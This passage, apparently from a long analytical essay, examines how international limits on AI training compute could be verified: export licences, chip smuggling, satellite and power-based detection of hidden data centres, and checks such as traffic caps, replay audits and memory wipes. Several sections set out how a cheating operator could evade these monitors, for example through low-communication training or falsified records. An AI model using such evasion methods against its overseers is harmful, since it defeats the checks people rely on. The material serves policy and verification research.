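- a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there
- a description of the physical security at the site
- confirmation that an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the country

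If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must also verify that nobody will pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission.

Astral Codex Ten argues that these measures go much of the way to Plan A, and that hardly anyone called them dystopian. That is fair with regard to the paperwork, but the conditions apply only to licences for shipments from the United States to China and Macau. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch, and it checks how fast the chips are, not where they end up. The rule does not require chips to confirm their location after delivery, although the Bureau says it will check applicants' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

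The quantity limit is also generous compared with the proposals to restrict AI. Exporters can send China, in total, up to half as many of each product as American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s, exporters could send China up to half a million.

### Smuggling

American prosecutors allege that chips have been smuggled on a large scale. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news report from June 2026, states that the US Justice Department charged three people in March with conspiring to forward $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 each, that would buy about 80,000 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in under nine hours. The true number was probably lower, because some of the money would have paid for servers, and a conspiracy charge does not establish how many chips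 reached China.

Since 2024, American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that they suspect of routing Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges as of 1 December 2026, and most of what the press has reported comes from unnamed officials. In the same week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced 11 hours of questions in Congress. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. If that is true, a register that relied on what the manufacturer knew would have missed those chips.

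FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter export controls, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after the H200, and American rules bar its sale to China. The group also points to an investigation into how advanced chips made by TSMC ended up in the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. Although the TSMC chips came from one of the most concentrated steps in the supply chain, counting them as they left the factory would not have been enough, and inspectors would also have had to follow them to their final user.

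### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with such diversion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, lists acceptable methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls the chips, and pings from a trusted server. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips exported to or moved within foreign countries.

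Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that any one method would satisfy the bill and that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection seems right, and the choice of method matters a good deal because a ping could reveal within hours that a chip had stopped responding from its declared site, while an annual audit might find it missing months after it had crossed a border.

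The practicality of location checks on existing chips is disputed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could carry out such checks. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Other companies have openly backed the bill and deny that it would hurt American sales abroad.

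The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill includes the Act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill also includes the MATCH Act, on chip-making machines, and the AI Overwatch Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) says the latter would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

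Even with all of this in force, the United States would be checking only on exported chips. China would learn nothing about chips in American data centres, and a mutual agreement would have to provide that information.

### China's own chips

American licences do not directly control chips that China designs and makes for itself. In another alert, FDD Action (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, who says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. This compares single chips and does not account for how many Huawei can produce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, China owns 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but that figure does not measure how many China makes.

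The gap between Chinese chips and Nvidia's matters less for a regime that limits training than for export policy. Five chips with a fifth of the computing power can do roughly the same work, though they use more electricity and need more connections. The MIRI agreement therefore counts Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Chinese chips, as a cluster that needs monitoring. China's chip factories would have to admit inspectors, as TSMC's would.

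### Why new chips are easier to track, and what could change that

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips will remain feasible even if smaller amounts of compute come to matter. Inspectors follow each chip individually, so they do not need to recognise a large building. However, theft in transit becomes more worrying when a violator needs fewer chips.

Tracking chips and, as a fallback, halting their production both depend on there being few suppliers. Every additional manufacturer of advanced processors or HBM gives inspectors another site to monitor, and possibly another government whose consent they need. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely the current supply bottlenecks are to ease. Export controls may speed this up, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has a strong reason to develop its own.

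Simpler factories that can make useful chips would be a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. But as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system, older and slower chips may be enough. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has already made processors for Huawei with older, non-EUV lithography equipment, and a regime that tracked only ASML's EUV machines would not have detected this production.

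Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a secret chip factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. That is probably true of a factory that has to be hidden, but a plant that openly made chips for cars or phones could produce AI chips on the side. The MIRI agreement covers any plant that could make AI chips, so inspectors would have more factories to visit as simpler manufacturing processes became good enough to make them. To slow this trend, the agreement would restrict research into better AI chips and how to manufacture them.

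## Finding undeclared data centres

Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. Millions of AI chips will already be in use when an agreement takes effect, and inspectors will have to find the ones their owners choose not to declare.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, group ten methods by how much access they need. The first group, "national technical means", requires little or no help from the suspected state, which is an obvious advantage when that state is hiding something. The methods for finding a site differ a good deal in this respect:

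| Method | What it picks up | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | construction, cooling equipment, power lines | nobody's |
| Thermal satellite images | steady waste heat, day and night | nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | the same features in finer detail | whoever controls the airspace |
| Electricity records | a large load that hardly varies | the utility |
| Ground sensors | vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | usually someone near the site |
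| Sales and customs records | who bought chips and other equipment | manufacturers, dealers, customs offices |
| Signals intelligence | network traffic | nobody's |
| Informants and whistleblowers | what insiders know | an insider willing to talk |

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include satellite monitoring, and five include whistleblower protections. None includes an estimate of the smallest site each method can find.

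### Cooling equipment seen from above

A data centre has to remove the heat its chips produce. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building may cover just 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. The United States has millions of commercial buildings, however, so even 3% of the smaller ones would make a long list. Analysts therefore also look at the size of the equipment, since a data centre's tall towers on the ground look different from the small units on an office roof.

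Smaller data centres do not need distinctive cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. Aircraft and drones can resolve details of a few centimetres, but only on the outside of a building.

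The main public test comes from Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 published a program for spotting data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might reliably spot sites well below 10 MW. False alarms would also waste inspections. If such a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors in a country with a million plausible buildings would be sent to a thousand that were not data centres.

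From this test and the facts about cooling, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre detectable in practice has about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that this estimate is based on a single open-source analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities. They cannot rule out that a state deliberately hiding its sites could conceal facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They have not tested this second range and call the uncertainty large.

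Satellites that can detect only sites with at least 10,000 chips would be adequate for enforcing some rules but not others. They could largely enforce the ban in *A Narrow Path*, since a site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but not the MIRI agreement's ban at 10^24 FLOP, which a site with only 1,000 chips could reach in a month.

### What an image leaves out

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and analysts may have trouble even telling a data centre from other industrial buildings. Thermal images help analysts identify data centres, because one in use may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day. They also help to show whether a finished building is operating. SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, told DataCentreNews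 UK that it can capture activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and that a future set of satellites could revisit a place up to 20 times a day.

Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* shows what analysts can infer about a data centre that nobody is trying to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, saw three finished buildings with their cooling equipment, a fourth under construction with 17 cooling units on its roof, and the outline of a fifth. It used images, permits and public statements to estimate that the site had 16 MW of power for computing and 20,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, somewhat less than the 1 kilowatt assumed in the 10,000 figure. A satellite detection limit of 10 MW would correspond to about 12,500 H100-equivalents at this site, and to more as chips become more efficient.

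Estimates of how many chips a data centre holds often rely on what its owner has said. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch assessment that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operating at one site, based on images of turbines that looked connected and earlier tweets by Elon Musk. Owners' statements are not always reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images for two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. If analysts need the owner's word to count chips at a site the owner advertises, they will be much less certain about a site the owner denies.

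### Electricity, vibration and network traffic

A data centre uses power at a nearly constant rate, whereas consumption in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. A steady load of 10 MW is easy to see in a utility's records but harder to attribute to a data centre, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, some of them as large as 500 MW. A load of 1 MW could also be a large hospital or a cold store, and one of 0.1 MW could be any of a great many ordinary businesses.

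Electricity records are most useful when combined with images, since a building that looks like a warehouse may have the electricity bill of a data centre. But the utility has to hand over the records, and it may not do so if its own government runs the site. The records also don't cover power that a site generates for itself.

Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of fans and compressors, including from underground sites that satellites can't see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that intelligence services already use such techniques to detect underground construction. Someone has to place the sensors near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

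Monitoring internet traffic looks less promising. Chips in a training run exchange enormous amounts of data, but almost all of it stays on the site's internal network. The outside connection carries modest, intermittent traffic, mainly downloads of datasets and software and uploads of saved models. Koopmanschap and Barten give no size limit for ground sensors or traffic monitoring, because a determined operator can suppress both signals.

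### Sales and ownership records

Investigators can also start from the chips and ask who bought them. Epoch has tried both approaches. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes its search for sites, which finds candidates through news, satellite images and earlier research, then checks them against permits and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, as of November 2025, the facilities located this way held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. The 15% figure shows how incomplete public information is, even though most of these owners had no treaty to evade. It does not measure how much a determined search would find, because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources.

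Ownership is easier to establish than location. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, but nobody has done the tracing. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and for more than 12 million chips, Epoch knows the owner but has not mapped the site.

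The records are weakest for China, where a treaty would need them most. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question in its title unanswered and tries to estimate the total in two ways, by adding up every chip China could have obtained and by working back from what its AI models need. Smuggling is part of the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling.

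Trade records can reveal individual smuggling routes. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, which at $31,000 a chip is some 430 chips, a tiny fraction of what Epoch thinks got through. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. Such records can help to prosecute a dealer or show how a network operates, but a count based on them would miss nearly all the smuggled chips.

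*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that the suppliers of these components could disclose their customers publicly or in confidence. If a customer ordered a large amount of this equipment and had no declared data centre to put it in, investigators would have the delivery address to check.

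### Intelligence work and insiders

Governments can track chip shipments in ways that Epoch can't. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Has Allegedly Super-Charged Its Efforts to Prevent China From Getting* relays a Reuters report that American authorities have placed location trackers in AI chip shipments they considered likely to be diverted to China. These trackers can lead investigators to a warehouse or data centre without the buyer's help, but they must be placed before delivery, in shipments that somebody already suspects.

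IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. This suggests that IFP considers present methods insufficient, although outsiders cannot know what the agencies already have.

People are the other source. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, security guards and engineers, and any of them might talk to a foreign agency or to an inspectorate. An informant can reveal what an image cannot, such as who owns the chips and what they are computing. But small sites employ fewer people, so this source weakens at the same sizes as the satellite images do. Whistleblowers also need a safe way to report and some protection afterwards, which a state that was breaking the agreement would hardly offer. (Reports about forbidden research, as distinct from hidden buildings, raise questions of their own.)

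These methods all produce suspicions, which inspectors usually settle by visiting the site, if the host state allows it. Inspectors should also check declared data centres for rooms that conceal a second cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing each facility with its design documents, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

### How much could stay hidden

Supporters of Plan A are more optimistic than Epoch's map would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare.

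The forecasts are optimistic because, under Plan A, the United States and China would both order their companies to declare chips, and investigators would have the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, which Epoch does not have. Very large sites are also hard to deny once somebody asks about them. But unlike the 15% and 78% figures, which are results, these are forecasts about an agreement that does not exist.

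The AI Futures Project estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China spends a year before the deal preparing competently to divert chips, and that the United States carries out its side of Plan A well. Plan A supposes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is equivalent to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100s.

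Epoch's estimate of smuggling is a reason to doubt the lower end. By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China between 1.4% and 7.9% as many chips as the 20.2 million. China might well declare those chips, and most of them may sit in ordinary commercial data centres. But if it declared only some of them, American sales records would not show how many were missing.

### What the hidden chips could train

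Of the 20.2 million total, 1.5% is 303,000. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million as chips, but the Epoch statement quoted by 404 Media gives the 15% as a share of AI compute, so the total is probably in H100-equivalents, and the calculation below assumes this. If the total were a count of physical chips, many of them newer than the H100, the hidden stock would be more powerful than calculated.

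There is a second ambiguity in the 1.5%. Astral Codex Ten applies it to the world's chips in one passage and to China's own compute in another. 1.5% of the 1.12 million chips attributed to China is only about 17,000, a difference of a factor of 18. At 400 trillion useful FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, the times are:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
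| 17,000 (1.5% of China's) | 1.7 days | 5.6 months | 4.7 years |
| 303,000 (1.5% of the world's) | 2.3 hours | 9.5 days | 3.1 months |
| 1 million (the rough total that Koopmanschap and Barten think might stay untraced) | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A hidden stock of 303,000 H100-equivalents could exceed even the loosest training limit in the proposals discussed earlier in about three months. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that a single owner has all the missing chips and can use them together. In practice, many will belong to small companies, sit in storage or have broken down. If the chips were split equally among 30 owners, each owner would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP and about eight years to reach 10^27.

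### Does a small covert project matter?

Missing chips clearly matter on an absolute standard, since they would be enough to break the rules. The AI Futures Project uses a relative standard and asks whether a hidden project could overtake the monitored ones, or reach dangerous AI before the deal has served its purpose. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team puts the covert project's compute at about a thirtieth of what the leading companies had before the deal. In the team's model, that project has roughly a 10% chance of building AI at the level of top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The same comment puts the chance that the deal dissolves or degrades by then at around 50%. Astral Codex Ten says a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project regards the model behind these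 numbers as very uncertain, and its staff had differing intuitions about it.

The argument that a hidden stock of chips would be small relative to monitored compute works best while the monitored projects keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that, under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. A hidden stock that began at 1.5% of the total and received no new chips would fall to about 0.015% by 2033.

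A hidden project can improve its software by copying ideas, without acquiring any hardware. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so a covert project could use all of it, including methods that the governments later judged too dangerous to use. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a project with a thirtieth of the leaders' compute could reach their current capability in a little over three years. Because ideas leak more easily than chips, Plan A slows algorithmic research and lets hardware grow.

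Forethought leans towards the reverse, freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. It worries that the large stock of monitored chips would make any breakdown of the deal far more dangerous, because an intelligence explosion would then go much faster. It concedes that software would probably leak to covert projects under its own plan, and suggests improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale. It is not sure which plan is safer.

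Under a full halt, such as the MIRI agreement, the hidden project would have no monitored rivals. It would still be small, but any progress it made would put it ahead. A halt may also have to last longer. If the 10% risk applied to the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 and continued at the same rate, it would reach about 25% over 30 years. The true figure could be lower, because chips wear out and there would be few replacements if the regime had stopped production. It could also be higher, because a team that avoided discovery for ten years would have had time to improve its methods.

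A much more efficient way to build AI would change the prospects for finding undeclared data centres more than anything else. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant asks how a deal could survive if both governments knew of an algorithm that made superintelligence possible on very little compute, since each could run it without the other's knowledge. A critic of Plan A, who wants to restrict the spread of AI research, replies that this would still be very bad news, with a 95% chance of human extinction within three years, and that such restrictions mainly aim to delay superintelligence. Another participant thinks a small laboratory is unlikely to find a new approach that needs little compute, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The Plan A team also considers a sudden breakthrough at low compute unlikely, because people have long thought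 about brain-like designs without success. It expects a covert project to have trouble using the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would be watching what those systems were asked to do. That safeguard depends on inspectors seeing what happens inside known data centres.

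## Checking what declared data centres compute

The owner of a declared data centre can still break the rules in it, because permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips. Inspectors have to establish that the chips did only permitted work. Full access to the computers would let them do this, but it would also expose the owner's models, methods and customers' conversations, and perhaps a state's military or intelligence work in the same building. Most research in this field therefore looks for ways to give inspectors just enough information to check compliance.

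How much inspectors need to know about a data centre's computation depends on the rule they are enforcing. A ban on training requires the least information, since training leaves physical traces that inference does not. To enforce a list of approved models, inspectors need to know which model ran. To enforce a rule about what people may use a model for, a person or program must read prompts and answers.

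### What inspectors can do today

Inspectors can learn almost nothing about what a server is computing by looking at it, but resident inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, follow the cables, and record who enters and which equipment they touch. Cameras can do much of this between visits. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a mostly electronic system that would still need cameras, sensors or guards, because no seal is certain to reveal tampering by a highly capable state.

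Inspectors can be most certain about whether the chips are running at all. A chip without power computes nothing, so inspectors can enforce a complete halt by cutting the power and guarding the switch. They can also limit the power. If a building with 10,000 H100s received 100 kilowatts instead of the 10 megawatts it needs, its owner could run only about 100 of the chips, which would need 9.5 months to perform 10^24 FLOP.

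Restricting power reveals no secrets and requires no new technology, but it stops harmless work too. At mid-2025 prices, the 10,000 chips cost about $310 million, and 99% of them would be idle. The finer methods are worth developing because they would let most chips keep working.

Power readings, which Kimpson and colleagues used in their simulations, are weaker evidence. Any method that infers a data centre's work from outside signals is hard to make reliable if the owner is trying to deceive the inspectors.

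### Limiting the flow of data

A large training run uses many copies of a model at once. Each copy is trained on different data, and after every step the copies exchange their corrections to the weights (the "gradients") so that they stay identical. Copies that only answer customers' requests have no gradients to exchange.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much data chips exchange when training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, and how much they send when serving it to customers. In training, one set of corrections to the weights takes up about 1.34 trillion bytes. If a training step lasts ten seconds, each group of chips has to send and receive a total of about 260 gigabytes (GB) per second. A group of 72 chips serving customers might produce 720,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At two bytes per token,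 its output would be 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second, nearly 200,000 times less than the training traffic.

A cap on traffic between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, could therefore block training and leave inference almost unaffected. At 10 MB per second, sending an update of a trillion bytes takes about 28 hours, and an ordinary training run would need to send one about every ten seconds.

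Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a proposed traffic limit of 1 MB per second on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training two small language models produced 2 to 3 GB of traffic per second between the machines, while answering text prompts produced about 10 KB per second. Of the tasks that ran trained models, image generation came closest to the limit, with peaks of about 700 KB per second. Video generation needed less because the chips spend much longer computing each clip. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need either an exception for loading or a trusted server that checks the weights as they are loaded.

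Owners would not have to reveal what they send and could encrypt all of it. The test software took little work to build, but it ran on the owner's machines, where an owner could easily falsify the readings. A treaty would need separate hardware, and the engineering company Amodo Design has built a prototype that uses a dedicated network processor to limit traffic. Under Plan A, owners would physically remove the fast network that connects racks during training, and inspectors could confirm this by looking at the cables. The slower network that carries prompts and answers would still need a cap.

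Training methods that communicate less are the main threat to this approach. DiLoCo, published in 2023, lets each group of chips train alone for many steps before the groups exchange results. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, it reduced total traffic from over 10 trillion bytes to about 100 billion, but the remaining exchanges were still clearly distinguishable from inference. Other methods also compress the updates. A rough extrapolation from Covenant-72B, a model trained this way, suggests a cap of 10 MB per second might slow such training only about tenfold. Covenant-72B used 20 groups of chips, and it is unclear how well the method would work with the thousands of groups a leading model would need.

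A tenfold slowdown would not be enough to enforce a strict limit. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about three days instead of seven hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable cap to slow training by about a hundredfold, which would stretch the run to 29 days. That would give inspectors time to react, but they would still have to detect the run. The same slowdown would be enough to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because a run of that size would take eight years.

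A cap between racks also does not limit training inside one rack. Seventy-two chips with the speed of an H100 could perform 10^22 FLOP in four days and 10^24 in 13 months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a cap would prevent reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Most of the computation is therefore inference, and only a small part changes the weights.

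### Recording the traffic and replaying a sample

A cap controls how much data moves, whatever the data are. To find out what the chips computed, inspectors need a record that the owner cannot rewrite afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes to create one with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Cankaya uses them too, in roughly these steps:

1. The taps reduce all traffic in and out of a group of chips to hashes and send these to the inspector. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the data.
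2. The owner keeps the original data on site.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data inside a sealed checking room.
4. A machine in the room runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output.

In the last step, called replay, the inspector rechecks some of the computations. If the inspector rechecks one in 1,000, any single false record has a 0.999 chance of going undetected, and the chance of catching at least one of *n* false records is 1 − 0.999^n.

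| False computations | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

This assumes that a recheck always exposes a false record. An owner could probably falsify a few hundred records without being caught, but that would hide little computation if each record was small. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion weights takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. To hide a run of 10^24 FLOP among such answers, the owner would have to falsify five billion of them, and rechecking even one answer in 100 million would almost certainly find some. The replay machine can therefore be much smaller than the data centre it checks. Cankaya adds that inspectors need only one failed check to catch a state that is cheating in secret.

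Replay requires the same calculation to give the same result twice, which doesn't always happen. Computers round decimal numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult in training software that developers have optimised for speed. It compares gradients instead and accepts small differences, within a range set by experiment. A cheater could therefore try to keep a forbidden change within that range.

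The repeatable software needed for exact replay may slow computation only slightly. DeepSeek reports little loss of speed from using such software in its training runs, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports a loss of 5%. Sceptics object that a single unrepeatable component can prevent the results from matching, so engineers would have to retest the whole system after each software update.

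Mismatches would also occur when nobody was cheating. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit, and the checking software may have errors. Cankaya expects a real system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. Even if harmless faults affected only one check in a million, inspectors would face false alarms every day. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheater pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine whether a mismatch was a fault or deliberate, but nobody has worked out that procedure yet.

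Training is harder to replay than inference because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Proof-of-Learning, a method from 2021, has the owner save these intermediate weights and record which data the model saw next. An inspector can then recompute selected stretches of the run, giving priority to those with the largest updates. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with outsourced fine-tuning, groups the steps by their sealed measurements and samples at random from each group. It also urges care about what a successful replay establishes, given later research on the security of Proof-of-Learning. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, detecting code and data designed to falsely pass a partial replay is an unsolved problem.

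### Who has to trust the checking machine

Rival states do not trust each other's chips. Cankaya advises each side to distrust any processor it did not make and assemble itself, even after inspecting it. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A machine that can replay a leading AI model's work is far more complicated.

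If the inspector supplies the replay machine, the inspector can be sure which program and model it is running, but the owner then has to worry that the machine will leak secrets. By one estimate, physical isolation could reduce hidden leaks to a few thousand bits per second, for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At 1,000 bits per second, stealing a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years. But a page of text describing a new training method, or a page of prompts and answers, is about 24,000 bits and would leak in 24 seconds.

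An owner who supplies the machine has much less to fear, but the inspector can no longer tell what program it is running. The inspector can check that the hashes match and see how much data goes in and out. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that a test based on such outward features can rule out the training of a leading model.

The proposal relies on the fact that inference divides into small, separate pieces. Anyone with a finished model can reproduce one of its answers from the prompt with a little computing power, and even a prompt of a million tokens is only about 2 MB. By contrast, the result of training on a trillion tokens depends on all of them, which is a million times as much data. Cutting the training run into short steps does not help a cheater, because each step needs the full state left by the previous one. For a large model,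 this state is 10 to 20 TB, at least five million times the size of the prompt.

Inspectors would therefore require the owner to divide all recorded work into pieces with small inputs, small outputs and little computation. According to the proposal, a data centre could not pass this test while training a leading model, even with an algorithm invented for the purpose. That is a strong claim about algorithms nobody has seen, and other researchers should try hard to refute it before a treaty depends on it.

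In Cankaya's own design, each side brings its own machines into the checking room, and the machines have to reach the same result. Only a short report in an agreed format leaves the room.

| Who trusts the replay machine | What the inspector can check | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector | the exact program and model | training methods, prompts and answers |
| The owner | hashes, and the size of each piece of work | very little |
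| Each side trusts its own, and the results must agree | whatever the agreed report covers | the report, and a little information with each fault |

### Wiping the memory

Traffic records do not show what a rack keeps in its memory. Undeclared training has to store its results as they accumulate, so regularly wiping the memory would destroy them. After each wipe, the owner would reload only approved models.

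The inspector needs proof that the wipe was complete. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to get it without trusting the owner's hardware. The inspector sends a short random number, and the owner's machine uses a fixed procedure to expand it into enough data to fill the whole memory. The inspector then asks for the contents of random locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply, which is long enough to look up the data but too short to recalculate them. If the replies are right, the inspector's data must have filled the memory and left no room for anything else.

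Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory. It then measured the speed of the calculation on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and used the result to estimate that wiping the working memory of one tray of the newer GB200 would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take over 24 hours. The drive in the test was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160.

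The owner would lose 3% of the tray's working time to a 43-minute wipe every day, or 14% to a 24-hour wipe once a week. Amodo Design is looking at ways to write to several disks in parallel or to keep the disks outside the trays. It expects that less than about 1 GB will remain unwipeable, but it has not yet shown this on a data-centre system. Amodo has also not worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

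Wiping would work best together with a cap on traffic. Capped at 10 MB per second, a rack could send out 864 billion bytes in a day, less than one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Any training results it had not sent out would be erased at the next wipe. Neither measure requires the owner to reveal secrets.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner's secrets would not have to leave the owner's machines. Such a proof is a mathematical certificate that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The owner first registers a hash of the model's weights. After the model produces an answer, the owner translates the calculation into a large set of equations and computes a certificate that the equations hold for the registered weights. The inspector can check the certificate without seeing the weights, although most current systems reveal the model's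 general structure.

Producing these certificates takes a great deal of computation. In one informal test on tiny models, proving that a single token came from the registered model took over a million times as long as generating it. Many people in the field conclude that the method is impractical for now.

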